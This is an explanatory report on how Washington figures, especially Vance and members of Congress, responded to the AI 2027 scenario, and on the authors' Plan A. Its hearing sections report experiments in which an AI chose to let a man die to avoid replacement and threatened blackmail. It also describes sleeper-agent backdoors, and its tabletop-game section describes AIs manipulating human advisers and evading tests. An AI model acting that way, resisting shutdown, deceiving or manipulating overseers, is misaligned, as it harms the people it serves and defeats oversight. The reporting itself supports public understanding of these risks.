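Vance's Catholicism explains much of his new vocabulary. He converted in 2019, and in May 2026 Pope Leo published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on AI and human dignity that warns of "new forms of slavery." The next day Vance told NBC that what he had read of it sounded "very profound," as *Vance hails Pope Leo's AI encyclical as 'profound'* (2026) reported. He added that "if we make it through this successfully," the moral leadership of the Pope and the Church would be a large part of the reason. About seven weeks later he warned about concentrated wealth, and his reference to wage slaves in the Samford speech echoes the Pope's phrase. He told Deace that technology exists to serve the human person, and at Samford he said that God gave dominion over the earth to man and "not a machine."

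Some of Vance's religious unease about AI has little to do with the encyclical's social teaching. Talking to the Christian podcaster Bryce Crawford about the end times, he said he sensed "some really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies. He gave the example of a burial ceremony for a retired AI model, and he called asking AI for marital advice "kind of satanic." Axios noted that this tone was far from the administration's enthusiasm for deregulation and data centers. He was troubled by people treating software as a person or a counselor, which resembles the concern about teenagers and chatbots he had expressed in milder terms in Rome.

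Vance's faith does not determine his policies, though. Before the encyclical came out, he expected to disagree with some of it, and he has argued with the Vatican over migration and the Iran war. But a year before the encyclical, he said in Rome that the Church should lead on the moral questions.

Elections explain the timing better. Vance's September interviews came in the weeks before the midterms, and Salon read his "half-skeptical act" as a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trump in 2028, though it found little substantive difference between him and the President. Deace told Vance that his audience complained AI was arriving too fast for people to catch their breath. Vance responded by supporting local control of data centers and promising that residents should not pay higher electricity bills for them. After the midterms, he posted pollsters' findings on the four issues that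 had moved voters most, which The New Republic listed as affordability, the Iran war, "America First" and relations with Israel. He still made AI a theme at Samford, although AI as such was not on that list, which counts against voters being the whole explanation.

Vance worked as a venture capitalist before entering politics, and Elon Musk is among his most prominent backers. Those ties could explain his consistent resistance to regulation, but they explain his threats of antitrust action and his interest in unions less well. According to Arvinte, Musk was among those asking for stricter government oversight of AI in September 2026, so Vance disagreed with him on this question.

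One explanation is that new models gave Vance a specific example to cite. In Rome he had feared a collapse of cybersecurity in general terms. By September 2026 he was complaining that Anthropic's newest models had produced a "cyber hacking tool" while companies that needed the matching defenses were "being denied access" to them. Vance offered this explanation himself, which counts in its favor. It accounts for his sharper language about hacking and his reading of Amodei, but not for his worry about wealth.

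Vance's job complicates each of these explanations. When he returned to *Interesting Times* in June 2026, Douthat pressed him on reports that he had privately opposed the Iran war, which he would not confirm. He suggested that it would be wrong to "whine publicly" about a decision the President had made, adding, "I'm not a commentator — I'm the vice president." Trump said in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. If Vance disagreed, by his own rule he would not have said so publicly. His statements are therefore good evidence of the policy he is willing to defend, but weaker evidence of what he believes about losing control of AI.

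### No later reference to AI 2027

Neither Vance nor Douthat raised AI in their second *Interesting Times* interview, according to the *New York Times* transcript, *JD Vance on the Morality of the Trump Administration*. The interview was an obvious occasion to return to *AI 2027*, since a year had passed and the Pope had published his encyclical on AI less than a month before. They talked instead about Iran, Vance's new book on his return to faith, and his relations with the Pope. The word "misalignment" comes up several times, mostly about American and Israeli interests.

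News coverage has reported no later statement by Vance or his office that names AI 2027. His reported remarks also do not mention AI 2040, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. AI 2040 recommends Plan A, a verified agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. Vance may have discussed either publication in private. But when he told the *All-In* hosts in September 2026 what he had been reading about the dangers of AI, he named Amodei.

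## Mentions by members of Congress and their staff

Web searches for AI 2027's title and its authors' names find no public mention of the scenario by members of Congress or their aides. This result is provisional because such searches can easily miss floor speeches, constituent newsletters and town hall remarks. Since June 2025, legislators of both parties have raised many of the scenario's concerns on the record, including AI escaping human control, AI taking over AI research, and a race to superintelligence. However, they had more readily available sources for these ideas and often named them.

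### The Select Committee hearing of June 2025

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party met on 25 June 2025, nearly twelve weeks after AI 2027 went online and five weeks after *Interesting Times* released the Vance interview. Members spent most of the 100-minute meeting on chips, energy and the need to beat China, but Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, called it "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history." Mowshowitz quoted Wildeford's account with some sympathy in *Congress Asks Better Questions*.

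The committee had invited three witnesses. Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defense think tank, worried mainly that Americans would slow themselves down out of fear. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that "powerful AI" could arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. He gave the date as his own belief and described the technology with Amodei's phrase about a country of geniuses in a data center, although the date might suggest that he drew on the scenario.

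Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who runs government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, came closest to the scenario's argument. He told members that the United States was in two races with China, the familiar one for commercial and military advantage and another toward superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of what they built. He asked Congress for a classified program to measure that risk, and said Washington should consider narrow talks with Beijing if uncontrollable systems seemed close. In his written statement, Beall (2025), he said more bluntly that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived," and that it may call for a treaty.

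#### Krishnamoorthi and the rogue army

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, spoke before the witnesses. According to the official transcript, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), he played a clip that he said came from *The Matrix* and showed the last humans fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control." Mowshowitz complained that the clip wasn't from *The Matrix*.

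Krishnamoorthi said the army was a form of AGI, which he defined as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. He then warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, which would "inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us." He conflated the danger of an AI that nobody controls with the danger of one that serves the Chinese government. He wanted no AI, American or Chinese, released until people knew it was safe, and he was working on an AGI safety bill. A rule about release would have applied too late in AI 2027, because Agent-4 turns against OpenBrain while the company is still using it in-house.

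While questioning Clark, Krishnamoorthi described an experiment that Anthropic had published the week before. Its researchers had told an AI named Alex that a man named Kyle wanted to replace it. Krishnamoorthi said that Alex, given the chance to let Kyle die, had saved itself and essentially killed him. Clark replied that Anthropic puts its models in extreme situations to study what they do. Krishnamoorthi pressed him for a yes, and Clark said, "Correct."

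#### Dunn on blackmail and sleeper agents

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a different Anthropic test, which he had read about in Clark's newsletter and Clark had outlined in his opening statement. Researchers had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company and let it see emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to expose the affair. Dunn found it disturbing that his computer might turn on him and use his banking data, and he asked Clark, "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?"

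Clark told him not to worry, because AI companies do this research, publish it and increasingly share the work with government testers. He added that nobody would hear about the same behavior in a Chinese model. Mowshowitz pointed out that companies publishing alarming results is no reason for people not to be alarmed by them.

Dunn then asked whether a Chinese AI could act one way for six months and another way afterward. Clark said yes, explaining that Anthropic had shown that a developer can train a model to seem harmless until a trigger word or phrase appears, after which it might, for example, write insecure code. He said checking a single model for such a "sleeper agent" would take one of his teams about a month, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt "a lot better."

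Both questions concern AI that deceives people, as Agent-4 does in the scenario. Someone plants a sleeper agent on purpose, whereas OpenBrain's researchers never wanted Agent-4 to mislead them and can't tell how much it has done so. The blackmail test is closer to the scenario because Anthropic didn't train Claude to blackmail anyone, although it did design the test to provoke blackmail.

#### Moran on AI that does its own research

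Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, brought up AI that does its own research and development, an idea on which the plot of AI 2027 depends. He said that modern AI effectively writes its own rules, unlike older software, in which a programmer wrote each one. His understanding was that "AI systems will soon have the capability to conduct its own research and development," sometimes in ways people can't control. He asked how the United States could best harness this capability while keeping Chinese systems from doing the same.

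Clark wanted the intelligence agencies to find out whether Chinese systems could do such research, and he wanted government and industry to study its risks at home. He connected the subject to Dunn's worry by saying, as an example, that nobody should let an AI that occasionally tries blackmail design its own successor. Nearly the same thing happens in AI 2027 when Agent-4 designs Agent-5, although Clark didn't mention the scenario.

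Moran also asked Beall what red line China must not cross. Beall described one that applied to everyone. He said the danger starts once a system as capable as AGI can build its own successors, because AI systems are "grown" rather than built and nobody can open one up and reason about all its parts. Moran said he absolutely agreed, but he still said the country had to win the race, comparing the moment to the days when America established itself as a superpower. In AI 2027, that same goal leads OpenBrain into the danger Beall described.

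#### Tokuda on losing control and Torres on getting there first

Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, used most of her five minutes on budget cuts and on whether AI companies should help pay for the power grid. Then she turned to superintelligence, which she said Beall's testimony had made clear was one of the largest existential threats. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems and so endanger everyone, however well America managed its own. She also asked whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own," could produce "an independent AGI or ASI actor" that the world would have to contend with. (ASI, artificial superintelligence, was the committee's usual term.)

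No one answered aloud because Tokuda had run out of time and asked for written replies, which the transcript does not include. Her statement was the closest that day to the scenario's race ending. In Rome, Vance had feared an America living under Chinese AI. Tokuda recognized that an AI might belong to neither country, even if it started out American.

Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, held nearly the opposite view. He wanted the country to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. He argued that the first country to reach superintelligence "will likely emerge as the superpower of the 21st century" and set the rules for everyone else. He asked Clark whether the Manhattan Project was a good comparison. Clark thought it was partly false, because private companies had created the most advanced AI, but he agreed that energy and computing power should stay in the United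 States. Torres then noted that China had added over 400 gigawatts of electricity capacity in 2024, while the United States had added just over 50. He ended by asking whether the 2022 controls on chip exports to China had been badly designed.

The slowdown ending of AI 2027 partly supports Torres, since America comes out ahead. But in the race ending, two countries that reason as he did end up with an AI that obeys neither of them. Nobody on the committee compared Torres's assumption with Tokuda's question, although she spoke only a few members after him.

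Other members responded more to the hearing's mood than to any one idea. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. He then asked whether too much safety would make America lose the race. Clark saw no such tradeoff so far and compared AI safety to seat belts, which helped sell cars. Mahnken answered, "Absolutely." Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, called for something like a Geneva Convention to limit what adversaries might do with AI at the extremes. Mahnken thought such an agreement was still a long way off.

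### Where those remarks came from

The terms "AI 2027," "Kokotajlo" and "AI Futures Project" do not appear in the transcript. Only Clark mentions the year 2027, four times in all, when discussing either when powerful AI will arrive or how much electricity it will need. The members' remarks are therefore all shared concerns, some only in part, rather than direct mentions.

| Member | Idea also found in AI 2027 | Source the member named, or the nearest one | Difference from the scenario |
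|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthi | AI breaks free of human control | A film and Anthropic's experiments | He expects the danger from China |
| Dunn | AI deceives people | Clark's newsletter and Anthropic's research | His sleeper agent is Chinese, and someone plants it |
| Moran | AI does AI research | None named | He wants America to harness it first |
| Tokuda | Any country could lose control | Beall's testimony | Very little |
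| Torres | The first to superintelligence sets the rules | The Manhattan Project, as a comparison | He assumes the winner stays in control |
| Moulton | Countries agree on limits | His own 2023 article in the *Boston Globe* | He wants to limit America's adversaries |

The transcript does not include the witnesses' written statements or later replies, so the title could still appear in one of those. It does not appear in Beall's statement, which matters most for Tokuda because she attributed the word "existential" to his testimony. His prepared text describes an "existential crisis," but he left out "existential" when he spoke, so Tokuda or her staff had evidently read the written version. Her question goes further than Beall did, since he warned mainly about superintelligence in hostile hands or without guardrails, and she asked about an AI acting for itself. She might have inferred that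 possibility from his statement or encountered it elsewhere.

Moran's remark is the hardest to trace to a source, because the phrase "It is my understanding" doesn't identify one. Beall's written statement doesn't discuss automated research, and Clark had not brought it up before Moran did. The source could have been Anthropic, an aide or AI 2027. The idea was common in the industry by then, and Moran used none of the scenario's details, such as its multipliers or its two companies.

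Members credited their sources fairly often that morning. Besides the people in the table, Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said he had studied the economist Daron Acemoglu's work on taxing companies in a way that favors hiring people over robots. The absence of AI 2027 is therefore slightly more informative, because a member who had it in mind could have named it as easily as Khanna named Acemoglu. Embarrassment about citing a story doesn't seem enough to explain the absence, since Krishnamoorthi had opened with a Hollywood film.

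Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a newsletter issue from the same week, praised the members for a grasp of AI that would have been unthinkable only months earlier. It connected the hearing with recent essays by Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, and Pete Buttigieg, transportation secretary under President Biden. It did not mention AI 2027, and it described a similar burst of interest in spring 2023, two years before the scenario was published.

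### Later hearings and statements

Three months later, on 17 September, a House Oversight subcommittee held a hearing on the future of AI. The transcript shows that its members again drew on older or more famous sources (U.S. House of Representatives, *Shaping Tomorrow*, 2025). Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican who called AI one of his favorite topics, read out a passage by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine smarter than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. AI 2027 is a detailed version of that argument, but Burlison quoted the original. He also had the subcommittee add to the record a Google article about an AI system that improves algorithms, the only article in the hearing's index of documents.

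The subcommittee's chairwoman, Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, cited Elon Musk's prediction that the "singularity" could come as early as 2026. The word refers loosely to the point at which AI builds its own successors and nobody can foresee what happens next. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, thought 2026 was too early but expected something of the kind within the decade. A few minutes later John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, attributed the 2026 prediction to Hammond. His mistake is a reason not to put much weight on where a politician seems to have got a date.

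Mace asked Hammond what worried him most about reaching that point. "That we lose control in some manner," he said, either of the AI systems themselves or of powerful abilities spreading faster than institutions could adapt. Mace responded to the second possibility by describing an AI able to hack every power grid in the world at once. Hammond had also told the subcommittee in his opening statement that powerful AI might come by early 2027. He credited the forecast to recent testimony by Clark, so the date can be traced to Anthropic in this case.

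Members of the Oversight Committee met again to discuss AI on 16 April 2026, at a subcommittee event called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power," which was an informal roundtable rather than a hearing. By then, the news had given them a more immediate worry. Many of those present were concerned about Mythos, a new Anthropic model, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report that Rep. Dave Min's office posted on his site. Anthropic had limited access to the model because it was so good at hacking.

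Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction" as it raced ahead. In September he had asked about trade schools and Russian and Chinese bots. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told lawmakers he didn't think AI would kill everyone, but he wanted the government to fund serious safety research. Beall also attended, and according to the report, this time he warned that America could lose its lead.

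Two other remarks touch on the scenario. McGuire also feared an AI that disobeys, but he worried that a military AI might refuse to take lethal action because it had reached its own conclusions about morality. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put sensible rules in place before, ten years on, "the house is on fire." AI 2027 leaves Congress out of its plot for much the same reason.

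In the June 2025 hearing, members discussed laboratory experiments and a hypothetical superintelligence. At the roundtable, many had a particular product in mind. The news report does not mention AI 2027, but it quotes only some of what people said.

#### Sanders and other senators

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, has returned to the subject more than most of his colleagues. The month after the June hearing, he said that the risk of AI controlling people "is not science fiction" and that very knowledgeable people worried about it. *Bernie Sanders (I-VT) mentions AI loss of control risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces his remarks. Sanders said he had spoken to one of these people that day but did not name them. His description would fit an AI 2027 author or dozens of other researchers. Sanders called the outcome "the doomsday scenario," which in context is an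 ordinary phrase and not a title.

Sanders's later sources are easier to identify. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* reported that he sat between leading American and Chinese AI scientists at an evening event in the Capitol and warned that competition could lead humanity to "lose control" of the technology. He also arranged a private briefing on 16 September 2026 for senators of both parties. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* named the speakers, none of whom wrote AI 2027: Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI, the physicist Max Tegmark and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra.

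Among Republicans, Jim Banks of Indiana made the most specific statement. In a letter to the Trump administration, he asked it to consider that AI might become able to improve itself without human intervention, and to allow for this when testing new models. Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) reported the letter on 5 June. Banks, like Moran, was describing the first step toward an intelligence explosion, but he was addressing officials who could act on it. The letter was prompted by an order on AI and cybersecurity that Trump had issued days earlier, and Banks wanted the government to apply the same approach to other risks.

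In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, wrote that the resignation had "jolted awake" some lawmakers. Sanders responded at once, promising a bill to ban superintelligence, and Common Dreams quoted him saying that the people building the technology admitted it could threaten humanity's future. The resignation had advantages over AI 2027, published seventeen months earlier, because it was new, Coxon had given up a job at a leading company over the warning, and a senator could mention it without first explaining a scenario.

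In a letter to Speaker Mike Johnson, House Democrats including Casar and Ramirez also asked for hearings, with AI chief executives testifying under oath and independent experts explaining the dangers. They argued that Congress had to act before an incident of the kind they described led to "a much larger catastrophe," and gave equal space to the threat of mass unemployment.

### What staff have said

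Legislative aides are more likely than the members they work for to have known AI 2027 well, but none seems to have discussed it publicly under their own name. The evidence about them is second-hand. The scenario's website lists congressional staffers among the participants in its authors' tabletop exercises, but omits their names, offices, parties and opinions of the experience. The claim is plausible, but the people making it had an interest in showing that Washington was paying attention.

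Some aides may also have heard of the scenario from advocates. In *AI Expert Predictions for 2027*, the Center for AI Policy called AI 2027 "a timeline we need to take seriously." The center, which Larsen used to run, was in the business of talking to congressional offices. It is unknown how many aides read the piece or clicked through to the scenario.

Staff knowledge matters because staff help prepare what members say. At the June hearing, Krishnamoorthi said his staff had asked Claude to write a blog post promoting eating disorders and it had refused. He then showed that the Chinese model DeepSeek had complied. An aide who had played through the scenario could likewise have suggested a question about loss of control, and the member might have asked it without knowing where it came from.

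### How far a search can show absence

Nobody said "AI 2027" aloud at the committee hearing on 25 June 2025, which readers can confirm by searching the full transcript.

A search is much less conclusive for Congress as a whole. The 535 voting members speak on the floor, in hundreds of hearings a year, on podcasts, on local radio and on social media. Much of this never becomes searchable text, and the Congressional Record and members' own sites would each need a separate search. A single sentence about AI 2027 in any of these sources would count as a direct mention.

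One indirect sign suggests that no member of Congress has prominently mentioned the scenario. Its supporters have been quick to publicize Vice President Vance's remark, and a senator's endorsement would have been nearly as useful to them. But when Axios summarized the scenario's reach in July 2026, it named Vance, AI researchers and the media, and no legislators. An obscure mention could still have gone unnoticed.

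Searches cannot show what members of Congress said in private. On 18 September 2025, the day after the Oversight subcommittee's hearing, about 80 people, including Democratic Representatives Bill Foster of Illinois and Ted Lieu of California, met in the Capitol to discuss AGI and global security. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarizes what the participants said about automated research, deceptive systems and loss of control, and it recommends that the government run war games on such events. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not identify who said it, so the summary could not have attributed a remark about AI 2027 to Foster or Lieu if either had made one.

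Reading AI 2027 leaves even less of a public record. People could trace Vance's remark to the scenario only because of the show he was on. If a member of Congress told a local radio host that she had read an alarming paper about AI, listeners would not know which paper she meant.

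## Briefings, exercises and meetings held by the authors

Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors say congressional staffers commented on a draft of AI 2027 and took part in their tabletop exercises. They have not named the staffers, and searches find no staffer, legislator or administration official who has publicly confirmed a meeting with them. They have published what they wanted from Washington.

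### Contacts before and after publication

The earliest contact dates from the winter before publication. In mid-2025, Kokotajlo told the writer Jasmine Sun in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that the team had finished a draft in December 2024 and collected comments on it. When Sun asked how the team had handled politics, Kokotajlo said they had asked people including AI policy specialists, employees of Washington think tanks and "some congressional staffers" how things were shaping up, and nobody knew. He said the team settled on Vance as the winner of the 2028 election, although he was not confident that Vance would even run.

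This claim is believable because Kokotajlo was explaining why readers should not take the political part of the forecast too seriously, rather than boasting. But the claim describes staffers informing the authors, not the authors briefing Congress. A staffer can comment on a draft without telling anyone else in the office.

Sun also asked Kokotajlo about his most interesting conversation since publication, and he replied that he had had too many to pick one. Later he mentioned that Vance wanted the Pope to get more involved in AI, so he evidently knew about the Rome interview, but he did not claim any contact with Vance or his office. In August 2026 he talked to Lawfare about how policymakers think and again named no meeting. The AI Futures Project's blog lists a dozen posts between June 2025 and January 2026. None has a title about a briefing or an exercise with officials, though the posts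 themselves could mention one.

Thomas Larsen previously ran the Center for AI Policy, which gave the team another possible route to Congress. Kokotajlo told Sun that Larsen had done AI policy work in Washington. The Center reported that Representative Bill Foster and many congressional staffers attended an expo it held in a House office building when Jason Green-Lowe was its executive director. Researchers from 14 universities demonstrated AI tools there that designed new viruses and faked audio recordings. According to the Center's *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025), federal officials also joined an exercise about AI and emergency services that it organized with Fairfax County. The exercise took place on 30 January 2025, nine weeks before AI 2027 came out.

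On the day AI 2027 was published, the Center for AI Policy recommended it to policymakers without mentioning that Larsen, one of the scenario's authors, had once run the Center. The Center also repeated its earlier requests to the Trump administration, chiefly for national security audits of the most advanced AI systems. An aide who first heard of AI 2027 this way could easily have thought its authors were proposing the audits, but the scenario makes no proposals. The Center's contacts with Congress therefore can't be counted as the authors' contacts, and searches found no account of Larsen using his old connections to arrange a meeting.

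### How an exercise runs

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, describes a game that he and about a dozen other people played one afternoon. Adler played the AI. Other participants played the President and the White House chief of staff, and one man played the whole AI safety community. In the game, AI developed as quickly as it does in AI 2027.

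Each round lasted 30 minutes and represented a few months. The AI became more capable with each round, including at training its own successors. Adler began by rolling dice, presumably to determine the AI's goals. Another player, who wrote online about two other versions of the game, explained that the person playing the AI draws its goals from a range that includes misaligned, aligned and mixed goals.

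In one of those versions, China's leaders were competent and badly worried about AI, and everyone else behaved as the players expected their real counterparts to. China tried to negotiate a pause but couldn't persuade even Brazil, a trading partner that was afraid to oppose the United States. It had nothing to offer the Americans, who were ahead and refused to bargain. At one point missiles destroyed many of the world's data centers, which made Taiwan more important because its factories could replace the lost chips. The AIs won by persuasion. Once they were good enough, everyone who mattered had an AI adviser, and the AIs exploited each human conflict for their own ends. The American companies had tested mainly for flagrant misbehavior, which the AIs avoided.

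Afterward, the participants discussed what they could have done differently. Kokotajlo thought China should have played more aggressively. China's player pointed out that the game starts only about nine months before superintelligence, which leaves China little time, and doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the game.

The other version ended very differently. This time the American government was the alarmed and competent one. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. Because the organizers had written Washington's attitude into the instructions, the games may be some evidence of what a determined President might achieve, but not of how likely a President is to be that determined.

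As for real officials, the scenario's website says that congressional staffers have played, while an encyclopedia entry on the AI Futures Project says only that participants came from academia, technology and public policy. Neither source names any participants. The player who described the two games cited the Chatham House Rule as the reason for not revealing who else was there, so a staffer could take part without the public finding out. Getting a seat doesn't seem difficult, since another participant in the same game offered a place in a future one to a stranger who had left a comment online.

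### What a claimed meeting can prove

Other organizations' contacts with Congress are better documented. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a classified briefing to the staff of a House committee, and people on both sides acknowledged the meeting. A committee aide told a reporter that the subjects included the security of critical infrastructure and Chinese copying of American models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). OpenAI said it had briefed several other committees that week.

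In July 2026, members and staff of two House committees played a war game about a crisis over Taiwan, focused on Chinese cyberattacks that use AI. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran the game. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) reported on the exercise and photographed Representative Shri Thanedar, a Michigan Democrat, at the event. Lawmakers are evidently willing to take part in exercises about AI, although the danger in this one came from a foreign government and not from the AI itself.

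The AI Futures Project's claims have no comparable support. They are still some evidence, because they are modest and real staffers could contradict them. It is reasonable to believe that some congressional staffers read the draft and that some played the game. It is not known whether these staffers worked for influential members, how much they took in, or whether they told their bosses. The authors could settle part of this by publishing a staffer's name or a meeting date, with that person's consent.

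The AI Futures Project has not linked its meetings to any event in Congress that people could look up. By contrast, ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, takes credit for two debates in Britain's House of Lords. The parliamentary record would show that the debates took place, but not that ControlAI caused them. ControlAI also claims in its *2025 Impact report* that it briefed more than 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year, a number outsiders can't easily check.

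Even an accurate report of a meeting can mislead readers about its effect. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, a volunteer for PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, wrote that his representative's office told him his calls and emails had raised its awareness of AI risk. They may have done so, but congressional offices have good reason to be polite to constituents who call repeatedly, and an aide could say the same to a think tank that had just given a presentation.

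Supporters also tend to make the scenario's audience sound larger. A video about AI 2027 included in the 80,000 Hours podcast says that the world listened, starting with "politicians in Washington." It then plays a clip of Vance saying he had read the paper. Vance is the video's only example of such a politician, and he had not mentioned meeting anybody.

### From early suggestions to Plan A

The authors had no policy program ready when AI 2027 came out. A few months later Kokotajlo told Sun that they were working on a "policy playbook" with their recommendations and a new branch of the scenario showing what might happen if people followed them. On 28 June 2025 Lifland posted *What you can do about AI 2027* on the group's blog. One suggestion was to log and monitor all the queries that certain powerful people make to AI models. A reader who quoted it took this to mean company chiefs and the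 President, and asked how anyone could monitor one person without monitoring everybody who used the same system. In a separate comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, the same reader argued that regulation would fail without Trump and probably Vance, noted that Vance already knew about AI 2027, and asked whether anything had changed.

In July 2026 the authors released AI 2040, a separate scenario that gives their fullest account of what Washington should do. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario is a recommendation, so it is deliberately optimistic about the American government, which follows the authors' advice. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing but is not listed as a co-author, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that every other country in the story still follows its own interests and tries to obstruct the United States when that benefits it.

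In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if development continued at full speed. Congress passes an AI transparency law in 2027, but the race goes on. By 2028 AI dominates the presidential election, and the candidates argue over five plans.

| Plan | What the United States does | Relations with China |
|---|---|---|
| D | Races as fast as possible, which is the default | No deal |
| C | Slows down by a few months for safety but keeps its lead | No deal |
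| B | Slows down a little more | Slows China against its will, with measures from strict export controls to military strikes |
| A | Develops AI gradually and in the open | A verified agreement to do the same |
| S | Shuts development down | An agreement to stop |

The authors recommend Plan A. Kokotajlo most fears loss of control, which he thinks is the most likely result if companies let AI systems build their own successors as fast as possible. His next greatest fear is concentration of power. He argues that if a company kept control of a superintelligence, its chief executive might be able to take over the country, and frightened rivals abroad might start a war to prevent it. AI continues to advance under Plan A. By 2035 in the story, AIs match the best human professionals in nearly every field, and governments are trying to limit economic growth to one doubling a year.

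#### How the agreement would work

Each government would assume that the other wanted to cheat. According to Astral Codex Ten, they would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or manufacture, and then track down the existing chips. Most of these are in data centers too big to hide, and sales records would lead inspectors to many of the others. The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 percent. All of these chips, new and existing, would go to licensed data centers that auditors from both countries could inspect. The data centers would use monitoring equipment that Alexander expects would take one or two years to get ready.

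Kokotajlo told Lawfare that some data centers would only answer customers' questions, and their traffic would stay as private as it is today. Slow connections between the chips would make training a new model there extremely inefficient. Training and research would take place in other centers, where everything would be public. Scientists anywhere could then check whether a company was following the rules, without relying on a regulator that might lack expertise or fall under the company's influence. Rival companies in other countries would also learn the best methods and catch up, which Kokotajlo wants because it would prevent a monopoly.

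If the agreement lasted for several years and then collapsed, a new race would be faster because the world would have far more chips than before. Kokotajlo roughly guesses that ten times the computing power makes AI research three times as fast, so a hundredfold increase would make it about ten times as fast. Plan A therefore gives both governments switches that can destroy the new data centers. Kokotajlo also offers what he calls a "very dumb" alternative for anyone who doubts the switches, in which the United States builds its data centers in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada. Each country could easily seize the other's data centers in a crisis, so the owners would destroy the chips first.

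Alexander wants the two countries to finish within a decade or two. Arms agreements rarely last, and he cites New START, a US-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in 2026. China might also have hidden the missing 1.5 percent of chips and be using them to build a military AI. The authors think this AI would need more than ten years to become decisive. Chips and methods also keep improving, so a university laboratory could eventually train a dangerous model without inspectors noticing.

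The authors think China would accept a deal because it is behind, and an enforced tie is better than losing. The player who wrote about the tabletop exercises similarly concluded that China would take almost any deal Washington proposed. Both conclusions assume that the American President would want to propose one.

#### The response in Washington

Searches found no federal official or member of Congress who has publicly endorsed or rejected Plan A by name. Axios reported on the plan when it came out, so people in Washington could have heard of it. Two months later, Vance mocked "a one-world governance structure" without mentioning the plan, which needs only two governments to begin.

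Kokotajlo put the chance that Plan A would happen at 15 percent when AI 2040 came out. By his Lawfare interview on 3 August, the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face had led him to raise it to 18 percent and lower the chance of Plan D from 30 percent to 20. He was also encouraged by a petition from 1,000 AI company employees asking for the government to have the power to slow development, which he said OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed. His evidence of progress came from the industry, and he didn't mention any official responding warmly to the plan in private.

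Kokotajlo had begun to doubt the way he had presented the plan to Washington. In AI 2040, almost nothing important happens until the United States reaches a deal with China. He now thought serious regulation at home should have come first, because voters already wanted it and Beijing would be more likely to join a system that was already working. Richard Ngo, a critic of the plan, had told the team that its talk of a race with China reinforced a harmful idea, since nobody wins a race that ends with humans losing control. Kokotajlo said they wrote about the race because "that's where D.C. is at," but conceded Ngo might be right. People had made a similar complaint about AI 2027 after Vance's answer to Douthat.

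### Kokotajlo's case for scenarios

Kokotajlo says that AI 2027 was not written to teach a particular lesson, but he defends scenarios partly for their effect on the public. When Sun suggested that warnings about a race might encourage people to race, Kokotajlo replied that he would feel silly seeing a cliff ahead and telling the passengers to keep quiet in case the driver sped up. He hoped that the more people thought about where AI was heading, the more likely they would be to steer away from the danger.

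Kokotajlo also believes that people learn from writing a scenario. During one of the team's war games, players asked their AIs to invent a reliable lie detector. This made a treaty easier to reach, because each country could question the other's leaders every day about cheating. The President also used it to test the loyalty of his own officials, many of whom failed, and a coup and a countercoup followed. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that the team had not thought of any of this before it came up in play. He added that dates make a writer accountable, since readers can check them later.

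The same method can test a policy, a use Kokotajlo calls "scenario scrutiny." He says that many ambitious plans for AI prove unworkable when someone works out step by step what would happen if a government carried them out. He told Lawfare that his model is military planning, and gave the example of the war games Japanese commanders held before the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one game, the officer playing the Americans ambushed and destroyed the Japanese fleet. The commanders dismissed the result because they expected to surprise the Americans, who in fact knew about the attack and won in much the same way. Kokotajlo said he hoped policymakers in Washington would one day take superintelligence as seriously as militaries take planning for battle. He said this sixteen months after AI 2027 came out, which suggests that any exercises staffers had joined by then had not become routine in government.

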